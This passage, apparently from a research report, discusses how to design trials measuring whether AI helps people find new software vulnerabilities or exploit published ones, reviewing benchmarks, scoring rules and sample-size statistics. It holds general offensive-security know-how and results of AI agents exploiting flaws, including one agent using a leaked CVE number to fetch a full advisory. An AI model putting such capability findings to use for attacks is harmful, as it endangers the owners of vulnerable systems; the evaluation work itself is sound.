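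Hints about where to look about doubled GPT-5.5's success rate in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Fudan University. Agents attacked 15 real web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities, without access to the source code. GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of the tasks when given only the application's address, and 33.0% when given more concrete hints, such as which pages were vulnerable. It still failed two-thirds of the tasks with those hints, so finding the right page was not the only obstacle. The agents also found flaws that the researchers hadn't known about, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

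### What people still have to do

Anyone who uses AI to search for flaws has to decide which reports to believe. This is easiest with memory errors, because a standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects them while the program runs. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real.

Other flaws don't cause a crash. If a login page lets a stranger in without a password, the only sign of trouble is that the program did something its makers never intended. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview is good at spotting these logic flaws too, but they can't check its reports of them nearly as reliably as its reports of memory errors. A trial that used only memory errors would in effect give every participant an automatic check on their findings, and could overstate how well novices with AI would do on other software.

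Skill at exploitation also helps a model check its findings. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its ability to build exploits, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Semgrep points out that relying on this test alone would discard real flaws that the model couldn't exploit. Still, better exploitation can make a search more productive even if the model is no better at reading code.

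Judging severity may also need an expert. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and a rating within one level of it in 98%. This agreement would be less reassuring if the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own. PentesterLab (2026) describes a case in which one Claude agent missed a flaw in a web cache and another found it but wrongly dismissed it as minor. A novice might have believed the second agent and moved on, whereas an expert might have looked again.

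In all these studies, people chose which program to search. The studies differed in who made the smaller choice of where to look within it. Mythos Preview ranked files by itself in Anthropic's search, while Mozilla's staff directed their agents to particular files and functions, using their own judgement and automated signals.

### New examples and new kinds

The missing size check in Larkview would be a zero-day, but of a known kind, because programmers have been forgetting to check sizes for decades. A new kind of flaw is a mistake that nobody had thought to look for, and it can turn up in many programs at once.

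Nearly all the evidence so far concerns new examples of known kinds of flaw. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview found no entirely new class of flaw in Firefox. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. Whether a flaw is of a new kind hardly matters to most attackers, because one of a known kind gives access to a system just as well.

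In *Can AI do novel security research?*, James Kettle (2026), director of research at the security company PortSwigger, tested whether AI could come up with new ideas for attacks that exploit differences in how two web servers determine where one request ends and the next begins. He had studied these attacks for four years, so he would know if an AI presented an old idea as new.

He first asked leading models to reinvent an unpublished technique he had devised for telling from outside whether a server alters a request before passing it on. None succeeded when he asked a general question. A narrower question raised the success rate to 5%. He then added a hint, the older idea that had inspired him, and the rate fell to zero because the models focused on the wrong part of it. Newer models, which he tried shortly before publishing in August, succeeded 30% of the time with the same hint. That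 is a large improvement within one project, but the test covers only one technique, and the hint came from someone who already knew the answer.

Kettle then built a system that broke 138 technical standards into 15,000 short fragments and used a model to turn them into 30,000 ideas for attacks. The system tested these ideas on websites whose owners allow such research and found about 700 vulnerable systems. One idea worked on more than 200 sites, so there were far fewer than 700 new techniques. Most of these ideas are new ways to cause a known type of confusion, which puts them between a new example of a known kind of vulnerability and a new kind.

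The system also proposed what Kettle considers a new class of vulnerability. A server may use the same code to read requests and replies, so it might act on instructions in a request that should only appear in a reply. The model made this connection only some of the time. Kettle recognised its importance, checked it and looked for earlier work, finding one partial overlap. He writes that neither he nor the model would have discovered it alone. He also found that the models made useful small connections but struggled with larger ones that he could see.

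Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, also from PortSwigger, says the system did best when Kettle chose which unusual results to pursue. If that holds generally, AI could give experts more uplift than novices in finding new kinds of flaw, even if novices gain more in finding ordinary ones. But the evidence comes from one expert working in his own field, with a system he designed around his own methods.

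### Finding compared with exploiting

Epoch AI concluded in June that Mythos Preview made a clear jump in exploiting vulnerabilities, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that any jump in finding them was unclear. Two sets of results that measure both abilities are consistent with this. Carlini and colleagues ran Anthropic's models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, and Lee and colleagues tried different models in their Windows agent.

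| Models compared | Finding or triggering flaws | Proving or exploiting them |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, then Mythos Preview, on open-source programs | About 250 to 275 minor crashes, then 595 | No complete takeovers, then 10 |
| Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.6, on Windows components | 42 of 64 vulnerable functions, then all 64 | Working proofs of concept in 5 of 40 cases, then 27 |

In both rows the stronger model gains more in the right-hand column. In the second row, Opus 4.6 found 1.5 times as many flaws as Haiku 4.5 but proved more than five times as many. Opus 4.6 had reached the maximum for finding flaws, so the test could not have shown a larger lead there. The proofs were only crashes, well short of working exploits.

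These comparisons are between one model and another, so they don't measure uplift. Let *h* be the success rate of people without AI, *m* their rate with an older model and *M* their rate with a newer one. Then

$$M - h = (M - m) + (m - h)$$

Epoch AI's verdict that the jump in discovery is unclear covers only the step from older models to Mythos Preview. Earlier models could seldom build exploits for difficult targets, so most of AI's help with exploitation probably came with newer ones. But earlier models may already have provided a good part of the help with discovery. Anthropic wrote in March that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". AI's total uplift in discovery could therefore still be large, and Epoch AI's analysis doesn't rule out the hypothesis that AI helps most with unreported flaws.

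Evidence since June has widened the lead in exploitation, where GPT-6 Astra completed *ExploitBench* and GPT-6 Cyber built 948 Linux exploits. AI's ability to find flaws has also become harder to dispute. EconoTimes reported in November that GPT-6 Cyber had identified 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, months after Mozilla had fixed a large number of flaws in the browser.

It is still uncertain whether newer models find more vulnerabilities for the same money. Semgrep's August comparison, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, suggests that Mythos Preview was worse than older models at finding a type of web flaw that lets users open other people's records. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 in the share of known flaws it found, and an earlier Claude model found 69% more. But Semgrep ran Mythos through a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once and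 judged its answers by a different method, so the ranking may reflect the set-up more than the model.

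## How can one trial compare the two kinds of task on equal terms?

In the fairest comparison, all participants look for the same flaws, but only half are given a description of them. If researchers also assign AI access at random, they can measure uplift with and without the description on identical software. Researchers have compared AI agents this way, but apparently never people. A trial with people would need about four times as many participants as an ordinary uplift trial, and its result could depend on how the researchers count flaws they hadn't planned for.

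### One flaw, with and without its description

Suppose a trial asks people to exploit a published flaw in Chrome and to find an unreported one in a small web application. If AI helps more with the web application, that could be because AI is better at discovery or because small web applications are easier to break into than Chrome.

Researchers could avoid this problem with Larkview, the fictional image library, by giving every participant the February version, which still lacks the size check. Half of them would also get the March advisory and the patch. All would have the same goal, such as reading a secret file on a server that uses Larkview. Any difference in success between the two halves would then come from that extra information or from chance.

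In a 2024 experiment at the University of Illinois, Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on the same flaws with and without their CVE descriptions. Its success rate was 80 percentage points higher with the descriptions. The gap was much smaller in later experiments, partly because they used different flaws and counted success differently.

### Four levels of information

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the description in stages. It used 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems, and somebody had paid a bounty for each flaw. One flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, lets a user delete another organisation's project because the code never checks who owns it.

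At the first level, the agent gets Lunary's code, a running copy and some user accounts, and has to find and exploit a flaw. The second level adds the flaw's category from CWE, a standard list of software weaknesses. The third adds the title of the bounty report, which shows that the flaw lets someone delete any organisation's project. At the fourth level, the agent gets the whole report, including where the faulty code is and how to reproduce the flaw.

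The table shows how many of the 40 flaws some of the agents exploited at each level, with up to three attempts per flaw. The models are from early 2025.

| Agent | No information | Category | Category and title | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 5 | 8 | 19 | 24 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 2 | 3 | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Research agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 4 | 7 | 27 |
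| Research agent with GPT-4.1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 22 |

The best score was 12.5% with no information and 67.5% with the full report. (The paper's summary gives Codex with o3 only 47.5% on the full report, or 19 flaws, while its flaw-by-flaw results give 24. Since 19 is also this agent's score with the title, the summary may have repeated the wrong number.)

Agents differed in which part of the description helped them most. Codex with o3 succeeded on 11 more flaws when it was given the title, and on another five when it was given the rest of the report. The research agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on three more with the title and another 20 with the rest of the report. A trial that gave participants only the title could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that gave them the full report.

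Part of the rise at the last level may come from a change in the test of success rather than from the added information. At the first three levels, exploiting any of the system's catalogued flaws counts, and the agent writes its own check that the attack worked. At the fourth, the attack must pass a script that the researchers wrote for one particular flaw, for example by deleting one named project. The agent can read this script, which helps it, but the target is also narrower. Codex with o3 exploited six flaws when it had only the category and title, but failed on the same six when it had the full report. Extra information should rarely do harm, so the stricter test is a likely cause, though with three attempts some of the difference could be chance. A human trial should use the same test for everyone.

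Information can also leak from one level to another. The title for a flaw in curl, the file-transfer program, included the flaw's CVE number. Claude Code used the number to fetch curl's own web page about the flaw, which in effect gave it fourth-level information, and it then succeeded.

### The gap depends on effort

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) has only two levels of information, which makes it closer to what a human trial could manage. It uses 40 critical flaws in web applications. In the zero-day setting, an agent gets the application's address and a list of eight acceptable results, such as logging in as an administrator or reading a protected table in the database. The one-day setting adds the short description of the flaw from the US government's vulnerability database.

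In the paper's results, the best agents scored 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, with five attempts and the GPT-4o model. But the introduction gives 13% as the best one-day score, so these numbers are a weak basis for estimating the gap between the two settings.

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports later scores for an updated version of the benchmark, using four open-weight models. It also tests a system in which, after a failed attempt, a model diagnoses the failure and edits the agent's instructions, tools and notes. The most promising versions then try again. The success rates, averaged over the four models, were as follows.

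| How the agent worked | Without the description | With the description | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 14.9% | 18.9% | 4 points |
| Sixteen separate attempts | 16.9% | 30.6% | 14 points |
| Up to sixteen attempts, revising the agent after failures | 30.6% | 37.5% | 7 points |

Simply trying again helped the agent much more when it had a description of the flaw. Without the description, fifteen more attempts raised its success rate by only two percentage points, presumably because it kept searching in the same unproductive places. Revising the agent after each failure nearly doubled its success rate without the description. With only 40 flaws, a gap of seven percentage points is fewer than three flaws per model, so the exact size of the gaps matters less than how much they changed.

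The same thing could happen with people. An extra day can help someone who has the patch, but may not help someone searching the wrong half of a program. All the groups in a trial should therefore have the same time and number of attempts. Even then, the result may not hold for attackers who have a month instead of a day.

### Flaws that somebody has already found

A trial can imitate a zero-day by using a known flaw and withholding its description from participants. The imitation is imperfect because a flaw that somebody has already found may be easier to find than a typical undiscovered one.

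Suppose Larkview has 100 flaws, 50 easy to notice and 50 hard. Reviewers have a 20% chance of noticing each easy flaw and a 2% chance of noticing each hard one. On average they will report ten easy flaws and one hard one, so 91% of the reported flaws are easy. Of the 89 still hidden, 40 (45%) are easy. A trial that drew its tasks from the reports would therefore be much easier than a real search of the same library.

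Flaws do seem to differ this much. In *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), five AI agents looked for flaws in 13 Android applications. Three of the 19 flaws they found accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs.

This could bias uplift in either direction. Easy flaws raise the success rate of both groups. But people reported most of the older flaws in public catalogues, so a trial built from them leaves out flaws that people overlook and AI might notice, like the 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg. On such flaws, a control group could score close to zero while the AI group scored higher. A trial that reuses catalogued flaws could therefore understate how much AI helps with discovery.

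Unlike a real attacker, participants without the description also know that the program contains a flaw worth finding, so they have no reason to give up and try another program. Researchers could make this more realistic by including a few programs with no known flaw and telling all participants that they have done so, but participants would then spend time on tasks that few will complete.

### Four groups of people

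In the human version, chance assigns each participant to one of four groups: AI with the description, AI without it, no AI with the description, and no AI without it. Statisticians call this a crossed, or factorial, design. With *p* as the share of a group that succeeds, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = (p_{\text{AI, told}} - p_{\text{control, told}}) - (p_{\text{AI, untold}} - p_{\text{control, untold}})$$

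The first bracket is the uplift for people who have the description, and the second is the uplift for people who don't. A positive Δ means AI adds more to success on known flaws, while a negative Δ means it adds more when people have to find the flaw themselves.

Suppose AI raises success from 40% to 60% among people with the description and from 2% to 6% among people without it. Then Δ is 20 − 4 = 16 percentage points.

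Each flaw should appear equally often in all four groups, so that an unusually easy one raises all four success rates. People with AI and people without it need the same description. The groups without the description, and any AI they use, must not be able to reach web pages that contain it. It is sensible to give the other two groups the patch as well as the description, because an attacker can often get both on the day a fix comes out. Intermediate levels of information like those in *BountyBench* would be informative, but for the same number of participants, each added level leaves fewer people in each group.

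Δ doesn't quite compare finding with exploiting, since people without the description have to do both. In the example, suppose that 5% of unaided people find the flaw and 40% of those go on to exploit it. That gives the 2%. With AI, suppose 10% find it and 60% of those exploit it, which gives the 6%:

$$0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.02 \qquad 0.10 \times 0.60 = 0.06$$

AI has doubled the chance of finding the flaw and raised the chance of exploiting it by only 50%. Yet Δ is strongly positive, because too few people get far enough for the better odds of finding the flaw to produce many successes. Researchers who want to measure discovery itself should also record whether each participant found the flaw, for example by asking participants to name the faulty function as soon as they think they know it.

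### The price in participants

Comparing two uplifts takes many more people than measuring one. Suppose *N* people each do one task, in four equal groups, and let σ² be the variance of a single result, a measure of how much results scatter. For a task that half of the people complete, σ² is 0.25. Overall uplift compares the half of the participants with AI to the half without it, so the variance of the estimate is

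$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

Δ combines four groups of *N*/4 people, and the uncertainty of all four adds up:

$$4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4} = \frac{16\sigma^2}{N}$$

The estimate of Δ has four times the variance of the estimate of overall uplift, so a trial needs four times as many people to estimate Δ as precisely. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm), a trial needs about 196 people to detect an overall uplift of 20 points and about 785 to detect a Δ of 20 points.

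Δ may well be smaller than the uplift, and halving the effect quadruples the required sample again. Detecting a Δ of ten points would take about 3,140 people. With the 157 participants in RAND's trial, a crossed design could reliably detect Δ only if it was about 45 points or more.

These figures assume success rates near 50%. Results vary less when nearly everybody fails, so a trial needs slightly fewer people if few succeed without the description. Detecting the 16 points in the earlier example would still take about 680 people, more than four times the size of RAND's trial.

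A cheaper design gives each person two tasks on different programs, one with the description and one without. Each participant then serves partly as their own comparison, and differences in skill between people matter less. If *r* is the correlation between a person's two results, the variance of Δ becomes

$$\frac{8\sigma^2(1-r)}{N}$$

With no correlation, the trial needs half as many people. If *r* is 0.5, it needs a quarter as many, which brings the 785 back down to 196. But the first task can affect the second. For example, someone who has just read about a missing size check may look for another. Varying the order, using different kinds of flaw and leaving a long break between the tasks would help.

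The number of flaws matters as well as the number of people. Zhang, Ji and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in *BountyBench*'s scores by repeatedly drawing new sets of systems and flaws from their collection, because a different choice of flaws would have given different scores. A trial with 800 people and four flaws could measure Δ precisely for those four flaws but provide little evidence about Δ for others.

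### Percentage points or odds

Even with unlimited participants, researchers would have to decide how to measure the difference. The example looks quite different when measured in odds, the number of successes per failure. AI raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 0.67 to 1.5.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the description | 40% | 60% | +20 points | 2.25 |
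| Without the description | 2% | 6% | +4 points | 3.1 |

AI helps five times as much with the known flaw as with the unknown one when the gain is measured in percentage points, but it helps more with the unknown flaw when the gain is measured by odds ratio. Both calculations are correct and use the same four numbers.

A similar conflict appears in real data comparing two models rather than people with and without AI. In *BountyBench*, Codex exploited five flaws with o3 and two with o4-mini when it had no information about the flaws. When it was given each flaw's category and title, it exploited 19 with o3 and 11 with o4-mini. o3's lead grew from 7.5 percentage points to 20, but the odds ratio fell from 2.7 to 2.4.

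Percentage points are the better main measure for a trial about risk, because they show how many more attackers succeed per hundred who try. An extra 20 successful attackers per hundred are a bigger problem than an extra four, whatever the odds ratios are. Odds ratios are more useful for judging whether AI changes the difficulty of the work, since a group that starts at 2% has little chance of gaining 20 points.

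However, odds ratios are very unstable when few people succeed. With 50 people per group, success rates of 2% and 6% mean one success in one group and three in the other. The odds ratio is still 3.1, but a rough 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 31. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, and publish all four success rates so that readers can calculate the other measure. The choice matters less if AI helps with one kind of task and has no effect or does harm on the other, because every measure then shows more uplift on the first kind.

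### Checking which flaw an exploit uses

Replaying an exploit on the patched and unpatched versions of a program, as Xiao and colleagues did, works well when everyone attacks the same flaw. But someone without the description could submit an attack on any flaw in the program, and the researchers can't prepare a patch for a flaw they don't know about.

*BountyBench* partly solves this with its "detect indicator". The software replays the exploit on the original system, then on several copies, each with one catalogued flaw fixed. The exploit counts if it works on the original and fails on at least one copy. In the Lunary case, an agent's script deleted another user's project on the original system but failed on the copy that checks ownership.

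An attack on an uncatalogued flaw would work on every copy, and would score nothing unless it visibly damaged the system. *BountyBench* runs general checks before and after each exploit, for example that the server still responds, protected data is intact and no passwords have leaked. One agent crashed an application, and its own script did not detect the crash, but these checks did, so the attempt counted as a success.

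*CVE-Bench*, by contrast, checks only the result. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of the eight listed outcomes, through any flaw. One agent, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without descriptions of the catalogued flaws than with them. Zhu and colleagues found that it sometimes exploited easier flaws than the catalogued ones. In a payroll program, for instance, it got in through the login form, while the catalogued flaw was on another page. On such tasks, a description can lead an agent away from the easiest way in.

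### Probes for unknown flaws

*MOBILECYBENCH* offers a way to recognise flaws that its makers didn't know about. The researchers listed things that should never happen in each of the 13 applications, rather than listing flaws. They wrote 495 automatic checks, which they call probes, to detect when any of these happened.

Home Assistant, for example, controls devices around the house and can unlock the front door when its owner's phone arrives. Only the Home Assistant app should be able to report where the phone is. A probe therefore compares the location stored on the server before and after an attack. One agent found that any other app on the phone could send a false location. Nobody had reported this flaw, which now has a CVE number, but the probe detected the attack because the stored location changed.

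The probes show that an attack worked but not which flaw it used. To identify the flaw, Zhang, Huang and colleagues replayed the saved attacks on patched and unpatched versions. They matched 120 of the 124 successful runs to a particular patch. The team can replay the saved attacks whenever someone identifies another flaw.

The researchers tested the probes for missed attacks and false alarms. They replayed their own attacks on 24 flaws, and the application-specific probes caught 19 (79%). Four of the five misses were due to gaps in the probes or the test data, and the fifth attack needed a live victim to open a file. When the researchers replayed an "attack" that did nothing, no probe reacted in any of 25 tests. This is evidence against spontaneous false alarms, but a probe could still react to something harmless that a participant does.

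Writing the probes took about 30 hours per application. Relying on general checks, such as checks for crashes, would have taken much less work, but those checks never triggered. All 124 successes came from probes written for a specific application. A trial that scored discovery only by crashes could therefore make AI look useless for finding flaws of this kind.

The same benchmark also varied whether agents had each application's source code. Agents with the source triggered a probe in 32.8% of cases and found 17 distinct flaws, compared with 28.8% and 12 flaws for agents that had only the compiled app. Agents with the source also had freer access to the internet, so the code may not explain the whole difference. In a crossed trial, all four groups should have the same access to the source, because it can help people find a flaw even when they know nothing about that flaw beforehand.

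### Counting the wrong flaw

Even participants who have a full description of the assigned flaw may use a different one. In ExploitGym, an agent has to retrieve a secret called a flag. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them without using the assigned flaw, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, 90 of them without using it.

Wang and colleagues read some of these runs. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the assigned flaw was impossible to exploit and searched the program for another.

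The benchmark counts only the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues point out that a program may contain easier flaws, that agents may already know of flaws in older versions, and that a fixed target makes comparisons between agents fairer. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% if only assigned flaws count, but by 8% if every captured flag counts.

In a crossed trial, the same rule could determine the sign of Δ, because people searching without a description are more likely to find a flaw that nobody expected. Suppose each group has 100 people, with the following numbers of successes.

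| What counts | Told, no AI | Told, AI | Untold, no AI | Untold, AI | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assigned flaw only | 30 | 50 | 4 | 14 | +10 points |
| Any real flaw | 30 | 52 | 5 | 29 | −2 points |

A discovery task should measure whether people can discover and exploit a real vulnerability with AI's help. In the last group, 15 people did so, but the first rule counts them as failures.

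In all four groups, the main result should therefore count any real flaw that achieves the stated goal and was not already public. Some people who received the description will then succeed without using it. The comparison remains fair because chance decided who received the description, and the result is what people achieved after receiving it. Researchers should report success with the assigned flaw alongside the main result.

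If someone without the description breaks in through a different published flaw, they have exploited an N-day, and counting it would blur the difference between the two kinds of task. It is best to prevent this. Researchers can start from the newest release of the program, in which the maintainers have fixed the other known flaws, and undo only the fix for the assigned one. If later changes to the code make this impossible, they can patch the other known flaws in the older version themselves.

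Someone still has to decide which flaw each person used. Replay settles most cases, and ExploitGym also uses AI judges that read the record of the attack. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 58 successful attacks. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts on all 58. The Claude Opus 4.6 judge agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted two attacks that had used unrelated flaws. Only the Claude judge scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview's 69 other captures may be a slight undercount. For the other models, both judges scored all 313 successful attacks. They agreed on 294, and human reviewers decided the rest. A human trial could use the same method, as long as the judges don't know who had AI.

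### Counting false reports

People without a description of the vulnerability may also report flaws that don't exist, and AI can make this much more common. If the trial allows unlimited submissions, somebody could have an AI generate attacks and submit them all. If each attack had an independent 2% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 50 would work.

The simplest protection is to limit the number of submissions. *BountyBench* and *MOBILECYBENCH* both accept one per attempt. People make slips that have little to do with hacking, such as uploading the wrong file, so two or three might be fairer. The limit must be the same in every group.

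Within the limit, a false report should count as a failed submission but should not cancel a later success. Participants already lose the time they spent on it, much as a real attacker would. Deducting points as well would require deciding how many false alarms equal one vulnerability, and there is no good basis for choosing that number.

The researchers should publish the number of false reports in each group and the time participants spent on them. Two groups might both succeed 10% of the time, even though one makes a single false report per person and the other makes eight. An expert could sort through the eight quickly, while a novice might waste the whole day on the first. If the researchers include a few programs with no known flaw, they can also see how often people with AI claim to have found a flaw where there may be none.

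## How should task difficulty be chosen?

Researchers should mostly choose tasks that some, but not most, unaided people can complete. They also need easy and hard tasks for both published and unreported flaws. If they pair easy published flaws with hard unreported ones, a difference in difficulty will look like a difference in how much AI helps. Labels and scores are good enough for a first selection, but the best check is to have people similar to the participants try the tasks.

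### Hard and new are different things

Withholding a flaw's description makes the task harder, because the participant has to find the flaw first. But many unreported flaws make easier tasks than many published ones.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A published flaw in an old web application, with an advisory that names the faulty page | A Windows kernel patch, from which the attacker must work out the flaw and take full control |
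| **New** | A missing permission check in a small application that nobody has reviewed | A flaw in a fully updated browser with all its defences on |

A patient beginner might notice the missing permission check just by using the application from two accounts. The Windows patch gives a strong clue about where to look, yet Anthropic's Opus 4.8 didn't gain full control using any of the 21 flaws it tried.

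Suppose AI raises success from 30% to 55% on every easy task and from 2% to 7% on every hard one, whether the flaw is known or new. Researchers who use only easy known flaws and hard new ones will find an uplift of 25 percentage points for the known flaws and 5 for the new ones, and may report that AI helps five times as much with known flaws. If they had used hard known flaws and easy new ones, they would have reported the opposite.

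The crossed design removes differences between programs, but people without the description still have the harder task. Using flaws of varied difficulty can reduce this problem. Without AI, people who have to find an easy flaw may succeed about as often as people who have the description of a hard one. Comparing how much AI helps on those two tasks holds difficulty roughly constant while novelty changes. Because the flaws are different, this comparison should only supplement the crossed one.

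### Labels, times and tiers

The simplest measure of difficulty is the label that a task's author gives it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a contest with easy, medium and hard challenges worth 300, 500 and 1,000 points. A hard challenge is not necessarily 3.3 times as hard as an easy one, since points also serve to guide how teams spend their time. Different authors may also give different labels to equally difficult tasks, which is a problem for a trial that takes its known vulnerabilities from one source and its novel ones from another.

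Competitions also record how long the first team takes to solve each challenge. *Cybench* (2024), a test from Stanford's centre for research on large AI models (CRFM), uses these times to rate the difficulty of 40 tasks from four competitions. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

First-solve time depends partly on who turned up. If each team has a 1% chance of solving a challenge within an hour, the chance that at least one does so is

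$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\% \qquad 1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99\%$$

for contests with 20 and 500 teams. The same challenge would probably look much easier in the larger contest. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, agrees with a reader that these times reflect the fastest group and not a typical expert. Teams may also leave a challenge until morning, or spend hours waiting for a program to finish running.

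Timing experts individually avoids some of this. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* used measured expert times for just over a third of its tasks and expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have worked through them. Estimates can be well off. AISI has put the human time for what appears to be the same 32-step simulated attack at 14 hours in one publication and 20 in another. An expert's time is also a poor guide to a novice's, because a task that takes an expert an hour might take a novice a week, or the novice might never finish it.

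AISI sorts tasks into four tiers by the skill and experience a person would need: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* associates apprentice tasks with less than a year of experience and expert tasks with more than ten. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the collection has 95 tasks and that outside security firms helped build the advanced ones. A trial designer can match such tiers to participants' backgrounds more easily than estimates of how long tasks take. But years of experience and hours of work measure different kinds of difficulty. Reading a very long program may take days without requiring rare knowledge, while an expert in cryptography may need only minutes to spot a mistake that most programmers would never see.

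### Scoring the parts of a task

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* offers a more structured way to judge difficulty. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, had someone who knows the solution score four components from 0 to 10:

- **Code analysis:** how much code there is, how readable it is, and how hard it is to understand.
- **Vulnerability discovery:** how complicated the flaw is, and whether it lies in one function or in the way several programs interact.
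- **Exploit development:** how difficult the main exploit is, how many techniques it needs, and how much extra code it takes to deliver it.
- **Expert knowledge:** how much the task demands from a special field such as cryptography.

A formula combines the scores of a task's components into an overall score close to that of the hardest component. Irregular considers a task scoring below 4 suitable for a newcomer, one from 4 to 6.9 suitable for an experienced researcher, and one from 7 to 8.9 suitable for an expert. Tasks scoring 9 or above need top-level skill.

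The component scores are more useful than the total for a trial that compares known and new flaws. Suppose a judge gives the flaw in Larkview, the fictional image library, 8 for discovery and at most 4 for every other component, for an overall score of about 8. Participants who receive the patch don't have to search for the flaw, so their version of the task scores closer to 4. If the flaw had scored 4 for discovery and 8 for exploit development, the patch would hardly have changed the total. Researchers could use the component scores to pick some flaws that are hard to find and others that are hard to exploit, so that the result doesn't depend on how well hidden the chosen flaws are.

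Irregular compared SOLVE scores with other measures of difficulty for 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. The scores had an R² of 0.79 with the challenge authors' difficulty labels, 0.83 with the number of teams that solved each challenge, and 0.72 with first-solve time, with the last two measures on logarithmic scales. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. The number of teams and first-solve time had an R² of only 0.88 with each other, so Irregular wouldn't expect any score to do better than that.

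These are good results for a score that requires no competition, but 16 challenges is a small sample. A rough 95% interval around the 0.83 runs from 0.57 to 0.94. Irregular also chose challenges across a wide range of difficulty, which makes a high R² easier to get. A score can separate beginner tasks from very hard ones and still be unreliable for choosing between two medium ones. Irregular reports that SOLVE performed about as well as the authors' labels, so its main advantage is showing where the difficulty lies.

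SOLVE can't score a CVE entry by itself. Irregular's example is Heartbleed, a well-known flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. Its difficulty depends on what the attacker is trying to do, which program uses OpenSSL and what information is available. A 2014 competition put Heartbleed in an old web server with a secret stored in its memory. SOLVE can score that version because the target and the goal are fixed.

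A judge also can't score the difficulty of finding an unknown flaw, because the score depends on how complicated and well hidden the flaw is. In a real zero-day hunt, researchers could wait and score whatever participants find, but the flaws that everyone missed would have no score, and the program would look easier than it was. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a flaw they already know and withholding its description from participants. The score still covers only the expected route, so if the program contains an easier flaw, the score overstates the task's difficulty.

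A full attack involves more than finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* adds intelligence gathering, avoiding detection, deceiving people, and planning to the score. It warns that the combined score may be misleading, because two challenges with the same score can require very different abilities. A trial therefore shouldn't treat a phishing exercise and a kernel exploit as a matched pair just because both scored 7.

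### Floors and ceilings

Uplift can't show if nearly everyone fails a task (a floor effect) or nearly everyone completes it (a ceiling effect). The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group shows what both cost:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

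| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 40% | 60% | about 95 |
| 90% | 95% | about 430 |

AI doubles the success rate in each of the first three rows, yet the trial needs almost 30 times as many people when the rate without AI is 1% as when it is 20%. Very hard tasks require larger trials because even a large proportional improvement adds few percentage points to the success rate. The low rates themselves are not the cause, since a five-point difference is easier to detect near zero than toward the middle of the range, where telling 20% from 25% would take about 1,090 people per group.

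In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which had about 78 people in each group, almost nobody completed the two harder attack chains. If none of 78 people complete a chain, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. If that happens in both groups, the researchers can usefully rule out a large uplift from the models they tested, but they can't tell whether AI made no difference or doubled the rate from 1% to 2%. Among 100,000 people attempting similar attacks, that doubling would mean 1,000 more successes.

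A low success rate in the control group is not a problem if the AI group does well. If agents like those tested by Sperisen and colleagues raised people's success on these chains from 2% to 50%, a few dozen participants would be enough to detect the difference.

If agents are so strong that everyone with AI succeeds on every task, uplift will depend only on how often the control group fails. It will be greatest on the tasks unaided people find hardest, which will usually be those with unreported flaws. That result would be true and could matter a great deal for risk, but it would not show whether AI is better at exploiting known flaws or finding new ones. To learn that, researchers need tasks that the AI group sometimes fails.

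### Trying the tasks first

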